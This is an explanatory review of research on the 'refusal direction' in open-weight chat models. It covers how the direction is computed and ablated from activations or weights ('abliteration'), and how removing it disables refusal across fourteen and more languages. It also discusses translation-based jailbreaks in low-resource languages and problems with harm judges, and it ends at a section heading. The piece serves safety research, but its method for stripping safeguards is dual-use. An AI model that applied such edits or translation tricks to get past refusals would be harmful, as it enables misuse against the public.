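# Removing the refusal direction from open-weight language models: effects across languages

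## Refusal and its direction in open-weight models

Developers train chat assistants built on large language models to refuse some requests, such as a request for a blackmail letter. Refusal is one of the main safeguards against misuse. In 2024, researchers found that refusal in 13 widely used chat models depends on a single direction in the numbers a model computes while it reads a request. When they removed that direction, the models largely stopped refusing. Removing it requires access to the model's internals, which anyone can download for many models. The first experiments used English prompts, and later studies have measured how far the effect extends to other languages.

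### Safeguards inside and outside the model

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which determine what the model writes. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights anyone can download for free. Users can run such a model on their own hardware, change it and share it. Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen models used in refusal research are all open-weight. Closed models stay on the developer's servers, and customers send them text and get text back.

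In the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. It may well follow a question with another question, and it does not refuse anything. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers, including polite refusals of harmful requests. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Refusal becomes the most probable continuation after a harmful request, without anyone writing a list of forbidden topics. This tendency is stored in the same weights as the model's grammar and arithmetic.

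A company that hosts a model can add safeguards outside it. The usual one is a filter, a separate program that reads prompts or answers and blocks the harmful ones. The company can also watch for misuse, close accounts and replace a faulty model. It loses these controls when people download a model and run it themselves. A developer may publish a filter alongside open weights, but users can choose not to run it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call such tools trivial to disable, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the same point. Casper and colleagues also compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, the company withdrew an update to its closed model GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not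 do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than three million downloads a month, because existing copies would keep working.

Trained refusal is therefore the safeguard that stays with a downloaded model, but users can tamper with it in ways they cannot with a hosted filter. Open and closed models can both learn to refuse, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, but the training is much easier to undo when the weights are public. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that developers have to assess a whole range of altered versions of the model before release, including versions with edited weights, and that current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail across that range. Casper and colleagues report that there are thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned (trained further) specifically to disable safeguards.

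The same access lets outsiders study how refusal works, which requires reading the model's internal numbers, changing them and seeing what the model does next.

### Activations and the refusal direction

A chat model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a list of numbers, thousands of them in models of the usual size, called an activation. The list starts as a fixed entry for that token and then passes through dozens of layers. Each layer reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result back on. The running total is the residual stream. In symbols, layer *l* does this:

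x₍l+1₎ = x₍l₎ + a₍l₎ + m₍l₎

Here *a* is what the attention component adds, using information from earlier tokens, and *m* is what a small network adds by working on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the total into probabilities for the next token.

A list of a thousand numbers is also a point in a space of a thousand dimensions, and many researchers suspect that models represent concepts as directions in that space. The further a point lies along the direction for, say, positive sentiment, the more positive the text. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction of this sort behind refusal. They ran each model on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, averaged the activations for each set, and subtracted:

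d = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

Averaging removes most of what is specific to individual prompts and leaves the consistent differences between the two sets. The length of the vector *d* measures how far apart the two averages are. Dividing *d* by its length gives the refusal direction *r*, a vector of length 1 that points the same way. Taking the averages at different points in the network gives many candidate directions, and the researchers kept the one that best controlled refusal.

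To test whether the model uses the direction, they erased it. The dot product r·x measures how far an activation *x* extends along *r*, and ablation subtracts exactly that much:

x′ = x − (r·x) r

As a two-dimensional example, suppose that harmful prompts have an average activation of (4, 5) and harmless prompts have an average of (1, 1). Dividing the difference, (3, 4), by its length, 5, gives *r* = (0.6, 0.8). A harmful request with the activation (5, 5) has a component along *r* of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Ablation subtracts 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose component along *r* is zero.

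A harmless request at (2, 1) has an extent of 2 along *r*, and ablation moves it to (0.8, −0.6) as well. It differed from the first harmful request only along *r*, so later layers can no longer distinguish the two. A second harmful request, at (1, 8), also has an extent of 7 and ends up at (−3.2, 2.4). It differs from the first harmful request by (4, −3) both before and after ablation. Ablation thus removes differences along *r* and keeps every difference at right angles to it. This leaves one axis in two dimensions but thousands in a real model, which is why one might hope, or fear, that the model's other abilities are unaffected.

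The opposite intervention adds the full difference vector *d* to an activation. In the example, this moves the harmless request from (2, 1) to (5, 5), where the harmful one was.

The ablation described above is applied while the model runs, but the same change can be made permanently in the weights. The residual stream is the sum of what the model's parts write to it, so if no part can write along *r*, the stream never has a component in that direction, just as if it had been ablated at every step. Arditi and colleagues prove that the two versions are mathematically equivalent, so every test result for one holds for the other. The permanent version is known as abliteration. It produces an ordinary model file that needs no special software, and whoever receives the file may not know that it was altered. Unlike fine-tuning, abliteration involves no further training and no examples of harmful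 answers.

### What removal and addition did

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. The families differ in how their developers trained them to refuse, so a result common to all five is unlikely to come from a peculiarity of one training method.

In the removal test, each model received 100 harmful instructions in areas such as fraud, harassment, malware and disinformation. The unmodified models refused nearly all of them. After the direction was ablated, the models refused far less often and gave unsafe answers instead. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the share of answers containing a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%.

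The addition test used 100 harmless instructions that the models normally answer but refused when the refusal direction was added. Asked for three health benefits of yoga, a Gemma model replied that yoga could be dangerous and that it was unable to provide the information. It also declined to list verbs in the present continuous, saying this would be illegal and unethical. The removal test alone could not rule out that ablation simply damages something the model needs for refusing. If adding the direction also produces refusals of harmless requests, the direction looks much more like a control for refusal.

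Ablating the refusal direction seems to act on whatever leads a model to refuse, while leaving it able to produce phrases such as "I cannot". When Arditi and colleagues asked an edited model to repeat a standard refusal sentence, it did so without trouble.

The edited models kept most of their other abilities, scoring on average less than one percentage point below the originals on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic. The largest Llama 3 model went from 79.9 to 79.8 on MMLU, a broad exam of school and university subjects, and from 91.2 to 90.8 on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. However, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 6.3 points on GSM8K, and one Yi model also showed measurable losses. All 13 models did worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Many of its questions concern conspiracy theories and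 stereotypes, so they are close to what a model might refuse. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama 3 model rejected the premise, while the edited one offered possible motives for the cover-up. The paper's claim of "minimal effect on other capabilities" is therefore fair for arithmetic but less so for this kind of truthfulness.

The effect of removing the refusal direction varied between models, largely because of the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the developer places before the conversation. On 159 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, a classifier judged 79.2% of the edited 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers to be successful attacks, against 7.0% for the original. For the Llama 2 model of the same size, the figure rose from zero to only 22.6%. Llama 2's default system prompt tells the model at some length to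 avoid harmful content, and without it the edited model's figure was 79.9%. Giving the same prompt to the edited Qwen model made hardly any difference, and Arditi and colleagues do not fully explain why the families differ. For open weights, the figure without the prompt is probably more relevant, since the person running the model chooses the system prompt.

Arditi and colleagues named the refusal direction for its function. What it represents is less clear, and they allow that it might be something like "harm" or "danger". In four base models, which have not been post-trained and do not refuse requests, they found that harmful prompts already produced activations pointing along this direction, while harmless prompts did not. This suggests that post-training connects refusal to a distinction already present in the base model. The researchers describe their result as an existence proof, not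 a careful study of how best to find such a direction, and later work disputes whether one direction fully accounts for refusal.

### Counting refusals and counting harm

Studies of ablation report two rates that are easy to confuse. The compliance rate is the share of harmful prompts that the model answers instead of refusing. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, defines it as one minus the refusal rate. The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts for which a judge, either a classifier or a language model, labels the answer harmful.

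The second test is stricter, because an answer can avoid refusing and still be harmless. Asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, an edited Llama 3 model agreed to help and then explained that the Earth is round. An edited Gemma model responded to a request for a bomb with a nonsense recipe. Both answers count as compliance, but the judge labelled them safe. An edited Qwen model did the reverse, opening with a standard refusal and then outlining what it had declined to provide. In the Llama 3 model where the share of answers containing a refusal phrase fell to about 1%, the share judged safe fell from 97% to 15%.

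Compliance and attack success tend to move together when the model writes the language well. Ivanova removed an English refusal direction from a Qwen model and tested it in Belarusian. Compliance rose from 0.24 to 0.99, and attack success rose from 0.16 to 0.91.

In low-resource languages, those with little text available for training, a model can fail to refuse a harmful request without giving a harmful answer. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested three unmodified open-weight models on harmful requests translated into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, a known way of getting past safeguards. The success rate was 96.0% when every answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, 62.7% when a trained classifier judged the answers, and 2.7% when a language model also checked whether they were specific and convincing. When the researchers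 read 50 of the final answers from one model, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The models were small and two were old, so the gap between these rates may be unusually wide. Still, a compliance rate close to 100% in a language that the model barely understands may reflect confusion more than willingness.

Stricter judges also make mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers, on a five-step scale from outright refusal to full compliance, and compared them with the verdicts of four automatic judges. On a balanced sample, the judges did only slightly better than chance, and part of the reported success of many attacks came from harmless answers that a judge had marked as harmful. The test was hard because most of the answers came from attacks that distort the prompt, and because one automatic judge had already marked every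 answer as harmful, which excluded the easy refusals. Ablation does not change the prompt, and the answers remain fluent, so its results may be easier to judge, but the experiment did not include it.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports errors in the other direction. Government AI safety institutes and related bodies tested two open-weight models in ten languages, and the judge disagreed with the human annotators on more than 5% of answers in six of them. The disagreement rate was highest in Japanese, at 18.9%, followed by Telugu at 15.0%. Most often, the model had given a warning followed by the harmful content, and the judge had accepted the answer because of the warning. Japanese has plenty of training text, so the problem is not limited to languages with little of it.

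The choice of judge can reverse which model appears more vulnerable to an attack. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an attack that succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge. With ChatGPT as the judge, the figures were 64% and 36%. But multilingual studies usually rely on a single judge, according to a survey of 33 papers in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026).

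Many judges work best in English, so researchers often translate answers back into English before judging them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, then passed the translations to WildGuard, an open classifier that detects refusals. If the translator is itself a safety-trained language model, it may refuse to translate harmful text, as *Translate, then Detect* (2025) found. A judge could then mistake the translator's refusal for the tested model's. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a multilingual safety filter, reports a Swahili refusal that an English keyword check let through as harmless content, and Yoruba translations that collapsed into repetition.

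Studies disagree somewhat about how much this distorts the totals. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) re-judged every answer after translating it into English. Its overall measure moved by at most 0.07 and hardly at all on average, although the correlation between individual verdicts was only about 0.8. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) found good agreement between the two methods for high- and medium-resource languages, but a noticeable shift for Zulu, the lowest-resource language it covered. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) judged answers in the original language because preliminary trials had shown that to be more accurate.

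For ablation, this suggests that large changes are more trustworthy than small ones. If compliance in German rises from a few percent to above 90% with the same translator and judge before and after, measurement error is an unlikely cause. A ten-point difference between German and Telugu could easily be an artefact. For the least-resourced languages, someone who can read the answers needs to check even a high compliance rate.

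### Beyond English

Arditi and colleagues used English instructions both to compute their directions and to test them. There are two reasons to expect the result to carry over to other languages. First, Wang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models share internal representations across languages and often use English as a hidden intermediate step. Second, the base-model comparison suggests that refusal builds on a representation of harm that the base model already has. If so, the base model may well have learned that representation from text in many languages.

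Removing the refusal direction may not have the same effect in every language. Safety training centres on English and generalises poorly, so a model sometimes refuses a request in English but answers the same request in another language. The model might have learned to refuse separately in each language covered by its safety training. In languages where it rarely refuses, ablation has little refusal to remove.

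Wang and colleagues test a weaker hypothesis, that a refusal direction from English works in other languages, and a stronger one, that a direction from any language the model handles would work equally well. Their experiment in 14 languages supported both for safety-aligned languages, meaning those in which the unmodified model reliably refuses. The practical question for anyone releasing or relying on open weights is whether a direction computed from English prompts alone also controls refusal in the other languages people use with the model, including those in which its refusals were already weak.

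## The 2025 experiment in fourteen languages

Wang and colleagues presented their study at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. They call the weaker of their two hypotheses English-centred and the stronger one universal. Under the universal hypothesis, English has no special role.

If safety training had built a separate refusal mechanism for each language, removing the English direction would have left refusals in German mostly intact. If the English-centred hypothesis alone were true, removing a German direction might have affected refusals in German but had little effect in English or Thai. The researchers therefore needed to find directions from several languages and test each one in all the others.

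### Prompts, models and judge

The researchers used the same English instructions as Arditi and colleagues. The harmful ones came from three publicly available safety benchmarks, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday tasks. The researchers used Google Translate to translate them into 13 more languages: Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Russian, Spanish, Thai and Yoruba. The resulting dataset, PolyRefuse, covers seven language families and seven writing systems.

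For each language, the experiment used averages over 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts to compute the refusal direction. It used a smaller set to choose the best candidate direction and another 572 harmful prompts for the test. The test prompts are the same in every language, so topic cannot explain a difference between German and Thai. With 572 prompts, the margin of sampling error is about ±4 percentage points at a compliance rate of 50% and about ±1 point at a rate of 2%.

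Before computing a direction, the researchers dropped the harmful prompts that the model was unlikely to refuse in that language. They judged this from the first word of the answer, comparing the probability of typical refusal openings, such as "Ich" in German, with that of all other openings. The filter keeps the averages focused on refusal, but it also means that a Yoruba direction comes from the unusual Yoruba prompts that a model is likely to refuse. Llama 3.1's refusals of Yoruba prompts typically began with "I", which suggests that the model often switches to English when it refuses them.

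To check the translations, the researchers translated the harmful test prompts back into English and measured how close they were in meaning to the originals. On a scale where 100 is identical, Dutch scored 91.4, Thai 81.6 and Yoruba 72.4, the lowest of the 11 languages they report. Translating back into English may have caused some of that loss. Still, the Yoruba prompts were probably the least faithful, and a model may answer a garbled request because the harm is no longer obvious.

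The models came from four families: Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Yi (from the Chinese company 01.AI). Most of the detailed analysis covers three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. WildGuard classified the back-translated answers, and the study reports only compliance rates.

### Refusal before any change

The table gives the percentage of the 572 harmful prompts that each unmodified model answered.

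| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| Spanish | 2.4 | 8.7 | 2.6 |
| Italian | 2.6 | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| French | 2.3 | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| German | 3.5 | 13.5 | 1.4 |
| Dutch | 3.0 | 16.1 | 1.7 |
| Russian | 3.8 | 9.6 | 2.6 |
| Polish | 9.1 | 12.4 | 2.4 |
| Arabic | 6.1 | 16.3 | 3.8 |
| Chinese | 11.9 | 14.9 | 3.1 |
| Thai | 10.0 | 21.0 | 4.5 |
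| Japanese | 25.0 | 22.2 | 5.4 |
| Korean | 29.2 | 23.4 | 7.9 |
| Yoruba | 82.9 | 74.0 | 56.6 |

Llama 3.1 answered 11 of the harmful prompts in English and 474 of them in Yoruba. It also answered at least a quarter of them in Japanese and Korean, which have plenty of training text. Gemma 2 refused most reliably, and Yoruba was the only language in which it answered more than 10% of the prompts.

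Wang and colleagues call Yoruba safety-misaligned and the other languages safety-aligned, which here means roughly that the model usually refuses. The safety-aligned label is generous in some cases. They mark every rate above 10% as a weakness, yet Qwen exceeded 10% in ten of the 14 languages, including all three that they chose as safety-aligned sources for testing the universal hypothesis.

### Removing the directions

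Ablating the English direction substantially raised compliance in every safety-aligned language and every model tested, including Gemma 2 9B and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, which had previously refused well across languages. The effect appeared across scripts and language families, so it cannot depend on words that the languages share with English. This is strong evidence for the English-centred hypothesis.

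The Yoruba results are harder to interpret because the models refused fewer prompts before ablation. Ablation raised Gemma's compliance rate from 0.57 to 0.87, which cut its refusals by about 70%, from 43% of prompts to 13%. Llama 3.1 already answered 82.9% of the prompts, so its rate could rise by at most about 17 points.

To test the universal hypothesis, the researchers computed directions from German, Chinese and Thai, which belong to different families and use different scripts. They ablated each one in Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Compliance in the safety-aligned languages approached or passed 90% whichever language the direction came from. In Gemma, compliance in Yoruba also passed 90%, slightly higher than with the English direction. Directions from Japanese, Korean and Russian also transferred widely.

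Directions from Yoruba transferred poorly in Llama and Qwen. They worked somewhat better in Gemma, which refused more often in Yoruba than the other models did. The universal hypothesis should therefore be limited to safety-aligned languages, as in the paper's title. It is less clear how often a model must refuse in a language for that language's direction to transfer. Refusal does not have to be especially reliable, since the Korean direction transferred in Llama even though Llama answered 29.2% of the harmful prompts in Korean. Ivanova later found that directions from Bashkir and Tajik, in which a Qwen model rarely refuses, also transfer poorly.

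Even among safety-aligned languages, the result shows only that the directions are interchangeable, not that refusal is independent of any particular language. A model might internally convert a German request into something close to English before deciding whether to refuse. The German direction would then be another estimate of the English one, and removing it would affect every language the model converts in this way. Both hypotheses would pass their tests even though refusal still depended on English. Wang and colleagues describe the mechanism as "fundamentally language-independent", but their experiment cannot distinguish such a mechanism from one that relies on this conversion.

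The share of compliant answers that were harmful is also uncertain. An appendix shows how Gemma responded in 11 languages to a request for a social media campaign mocking overweight people. The original model declined every time, and the ablated model complied every time, but its Korean answer was a campaign encouraging people to feel positive about their bodies. Wang and colleagues point this out and say that such cases make up a fairly small fraction of compliant answers. The Japanese answer is similar. It is titled "Love Your Shape" and invites people to post photographs of the parts of their bodies they like. Two of 11 answers to a single prompt are too few to estimate how common such cases are, but they are a reason not to assume that a 90% compliance rate means 90% of the answers were harmful.

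### Adding the directions

The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse, adding the English, German and Thai directions to the activations while the models processed harmful prompts. Compliance fell to nearly zero in most languages. In Gemma, adding the English direction reduced compliance to 0% in most languages.

Adding the English direction again had less effect in Yoruba, where Gemma's compliance fell from a little under 60% to 28%. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of inducing or removing refusal where "the concept of safety alignment does not exist". That explanation seems too strong for Gemma. Adding the direction still halved its compliance in Yoruba, and removing the direction eliminated most of its refusals, so the model must have some refusal mechanism in Yoruba that the English direction affects.

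All the prompts were harmful, and the earlier English experiments had shown that adding the refusal direction makes models refuse harmless requests too. These results therefore do not establish that adding it is a workable defence.

### What parallel directions imply

To explain the transfer, Wang and colleagues compared the directions across languages and found them approximately parallel. They used cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors of length 1, which equals 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

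The effect of removing one direction on another follows from this number. Let *r* be the English refusal direction and *s* the German one, both of length 1, with cosine similarity *c* = r·s. Ablating *r* from *s* gives

s′ = s − c r

The squared length of what remains is

|s′|² = s·s − 2c (r·s) + c² (r·r) = 1 − 2c² + c² = 1 − c²

so a fraction √(1 − c²) of the German direction is left. The German direction runs from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one. If ablation acts on those activations once, the gap between the two averages shrinks to the same fraction.

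For example, let *r* be (0.6, 0.8) and *s* be (0.8, 0.6). Their cosine similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. Ablating *r* from *s* leaves (0.8, 0.6) − 0.96 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.224, −0.168), which has length 0.28.

If the two directions are perfectly parallel, ablating one leaves nothing of the other, which is the simplest explanation for the transfer. But the remainder grows quickly as the directions diverge. It is 0.14 at a cosine similarity of 0.99, 0.44 at 0.9, and 0.93 at 0.37, where ablation would remove little of the German direction. Wang and colleagues present their similarities as heat maps without printed values, so these figures illustrate the formula and are not measurements from the study.

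When two directions have a similarity of 0.9, ablating one leaves almost half of the other, even though most people would call them nearly parallel. If German refusals depended on the whole German direction, one might expect a fair number of them to survive, but almost none did in the experiment.

### Why cosine similarity does not predict behaviour

A refusal direction probably contains more than refusal. Subtracting the averages keeps every consistent difference between the two sets of prompts. Harmful prompts mention weapons and fraud, while harmless ones mention recipes and essays. The sets also come from different benchmarks, whose prompts are phrased differently. Google Translate may also handle the two kinds of text differently, in ways that vary by language. All of these differences go into the difference vector, whether or not the model uses them in deciding to refuse.

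Two constructed cases show how misleading the cosine can be. In the first, refusal in both languages depends on a single axis *u*, and the English difference vector lies exactly along it. The German vector contains the same amount of *u* plus 2.5 times as much of something irrelevant, *n*, at right angles to it:

d(English) = u

d(German) = u + 2.5 n

The cosine similarity between the English and German vectors is 1/√(1 + 2.5²), or about 0.37. Ablating the English direction leaves 93% of the German vector's length, but refusal disappears in both languages because the remainder lies entirely along *n*.

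In the second case, refusal depends on *u* in English and on a different axis *v* in German. Both difference vectors also contain a large shared component *t*, perhaps the topic of crime, with all three axes at right angles:

d(English) = 3t + u

d(German) = 3t + v

The cosine similarity is now 0.9. Ablating the English direction removes most of *t* from the German vector but none of *v*, so the model keeps refusing in German. Transfer can therefore be complete at a similarity of 0.37 and absent at 0.9, because it depends on how much of the axis the model actually uses lies along the removed direction.

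There is good evidence that real difference vectors contain such unrelated matter. Wang and colleagues chose each refusal direction from many candidates, looking for one that greatly reduced refusal but otherwise changed the model's output little. In Llama 3.1, ablating the chosen direction cut the refusal rate from 0.99 to 0.02 and lowered the MMLU exam score only from 68.5 to 68.0. They also ablated two rejected candidates, produced by the same kind of subtraction, and both evidently contained something that ordinary tasks depend on. Ablating one left refusal complete but lowered the MMLU score to 65.8. Ablating the other reduced the refusal rate only to 0.55 and lowered the score on a set of school science questions from 52.4 to 32.8.

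Even a direction that controls refusal well may also affect other abilities. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that ablating a difference-of-means direction generally lowered scores in mathematics, science and general reasoning across four models that write out their reasoning before answering. That direction came from activations during the written reasoning, so it may not resemble the one in Wang and colleagues' Llama model.

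Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and tested the same three models. They computed a single direction from the pooled activations of ten languages with abundant text. In Qwen and Gemma, ablating this direction reduced refusal more than ablating the English one did, and in Llama the effect was about the same. This is consistent with each language's direction combining a shared refusal component with a language-specific one, because averaging over several languages should cancel some of the language-specific part.

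Another remedy is to weight prompts by how the model responds to them rather than by which list they came from. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, did this for a related problem, in which a model proposes harmful actions through software tools, sometimes while refusing in words. They measured how often the model proposed an unsafe action for each request and looked for the direction in which its activations varied with that frequency. Using a direction computed from five other languages reduced unsafe proposals in Arabic by about 22 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B. Transfer across languages is therefore not limited to directions computed as differences of means, or to refusals in text.

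Studies that measure geometry without behaviour need cautious reading for the same reason. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, compared English refusal directions with those from Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. The cosine similarities were all close to zero (−0.15 to 0.14), except for Swahili in Llama (0.46). These figures contradict the idea that refusal directions are parallel in all languages, and Oppong and colleagues conclude that English safety training barely carries over to the four languages. But they mainly analysed activations, not answers, and a low cosine does not show whether ablating the English direction would change what the models write. In Ivanova's experiment, the Bashkir and English directions were almost exactly at right angles (cosine about −0.01), yet ablating the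 English one still eliminated most of the model's few refusals in Bashkir.

Intervening on the model is a better test. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) describes a multilingual model in which one direction separated refusals from compliant answers cleanly but did not reliably make the model refuse when added to the activations. Adding a second direction, which represented harm at an earlier stage of processing, restored refusal in 65% of the harmful cases in Indian languages that the model had been answering, and caused refusal in only 4% of harmless ones. Wang and colleagues' study is strong on this point because its main claims rest on removing and adding directions, and it uses the cosines only to explain the result.

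Refusal may also be linked to the language in which a model answers. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) examined Llama, Qwen and Gemma with sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into many simpler components. In the later layers of Llama and Qwen, components linked to safe or harmful answers pointed in similar directions to components that identify the language of the prompt. In Gemma, the two were largely separate. Changing the safety components sometimes changed the language of the answer, in one case completely. Ablating a refusal direction is a different intervention and might not have this side effect. If it did, Wang and colleagues' compliance rates would not show it, because the judge read every answer in English, whatever language the model had used. Their published Gemma examples do stay in the language of the prompt, apart from a few English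 slogans.

### Separation between harmful and harmless prompts

Wang and colleagues offer their second geometric finding as an explanation for why models refuse much less in some languages than in others, even if the directions are parallel. When they plotted the activations, harmful and harmless English prompts formed two distinct clusters, while in other languages the clusters lay closer together or overlapped. Harmful prompts that the model answered fell between the clusters.

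They measured the separation with the silhouette score. For each prompt, let *a* be its average distance to the other prompts in its own group and *b* its average distance to the prompts in the other group. Its score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

and the silhouette score is the average over all prompts. If the other group is twice as far away as a prompt's own group, the prompt scores 0.5. If both are equally far away, it scores 0, and a negative score means that it lies closer to the wrong group.

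| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.496 | 0.389 | 0.306 |
| German | 0.218 | 0.241 | 0.288 |
| Chinese | 0.227 | 0.196 | 0.283 |
| Thai | 0.241 | 0.214 | 0.276 |
| Korean | 0.253 | 0.223 | 0.287 |
| Yoruba | 0.317 | 0.288 | 0.230 |

English has the highest score in all three models. The gap is widest in Llama and narrow in Gemma, which also refuses most consistently across languages. So far, these results support the explanation.

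The pattern mostly does not hold among the other languages. In Llama, harmful and harmless prompts separate better in Yoruba (silhouette score 0.317) than in German (0.218), although the model answered 82.9% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Korean also scores above German, although its compliance rate is eight times as high. Qwen shows the same reversal for Yoruba, and Yoruba comes last only in Gemma. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact group, which raises the score even though the group lies close to the harmless one. If so, the silhouette score is a poor guide to how vulnerable a language is.

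A further test supports the idea that where a prompt's activation lies between the clusters affects whether the model refuses it. The researchers took the average activation of the harmful prompts that a model had answered and subtracted the average for those it had refused. Adding this difference to the activations of refused prompts made the models answer between about 20% and 100% of them, depending on the model and language. Subtracting it from those of answered prompts made the models refuse at least three-quarters of them. Some of these groups must have been small, since Gemma had answered only eight of the 572 German test prompts.

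The silhouette score is weak partly because it uses distances in the whole activation space, including thousands of dimensions unrelated to refusal. Aziz and colleagues looked only at position along the pooled direction and measured how often a randomly chosen harmful prompt lies further along it than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 50% would be chance. The figure was above 85% in most of the 23 languages, including several cases in which the model seldom refused, so the information that a request was harmful was usually present in the activations.

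In languages with little text, harmful prompts tended to lie less far along the refusal direction, so fewer of them reached the range in which the models refuse. Suppose a model refuses prompts that lie above 6 on this direction. If English harmful prompts average 8 and harmless ones 2, it refuses correctly. If the averages in another language are 5 and 1, the two groups are still easy to tell apart, but the model answers most of the harmful requests. Consistent with this, Aziz and colleagues could restore many refusals by adding the direction, and they had to add more of it in languages with less text. The models still answered some harmful prompts, so lower positions along the direction do not explain every failure.

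This improves on the original explanation and is consistent with the removal results. Wang and colleagues found that Gemma refused less often in Yoruba to begin with, and that removing the direction eliminated most of those refusals. A weaker signal along a shared direction would produce both results.

### How far the results extend

Wang and colleagues changed activations while the models ran and did not edit any weights. A full edit of the weights would have the same effect, but people who publish modified models may edit only some of the weights or combine the edit with other changes. Later tests used modified Llama and Gemma 4 models that people can download.

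The models are also small and date from 2024. Larger or newer models, especially those with more safety training in other languages, could represent refusal differently.

All the non-English prompts are machine translations of requests that English speakers wrote. This makes the languages comparable, but it leaves out harms that depend on local politics, slang or custom. A model might refuse a translated request for a defamatory article but fail to recognise an insult that any native speaker would understand. PolyRefuse cannot show whether refusing requests that involve these local harms depends on the same direction.

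The most serious gap concerns languages with little text. Wang and colleagues describe Polish, Thai and Yoruba as mid- or low-resource languages. On a standard scale that Ivanova cites, which runs from 0 to 5 (most resources), Polish is in class 4, Thai in class 3 and Yoruba in class 2. Yoruba is therefore the only clearly low-resource language in the experiment, and it is also the only one that behaved differently. One example is not enough to tell whether the difference comes from the shortage of text, the lack of refusals or something particular to Yoruba.

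## Languages in which the model refuses less

Ivanova repeated the experiment in October 2026 with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik to find out whether Yoruba was a special case. The new experiment used the same English prompts, method of computing directions and judge as the 2025 study, but a larger model, Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters.

### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Belarusian is a Slavic language close to Russian. Bashkir is a Turkic language from Bashkortostan in Russia, with about 1.1 million native speakers. Tajik is closely related to Persian but uses the Cyrillic alphabet. Bashkir and Tajik are in class 1 on the same resource scale as before, below Yoruba. Belarusian is in class 3, like Thai, so we can learn little from its results about the languages with the least text.

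Before any change, the model answered 4.9% of the harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Ivanova describes English as safety-aligned, Belarusian as partially aligned and the other three as strongly misaligned.

The number of speakers does not explain these differences, since Tajik has more native speakers than Belarusian. Similarity to a well-covered language may help in Belarusian, but it does not seem to help much in Tajik. Aziz and colleagues found that a smaller Qwen 2.5 model refused 67% of harmful prompts in Persian, which Tajik speakers can largely understand. The two studies used different judges and models, but the contrast suggests that refusals do not automatically transfer to a related language in another script.

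Ivanova computed a refusal direction from each of the four languages, removed it and tested the model in all four. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts the model answered.

| Direction removed | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
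| Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

### The ceiling problem

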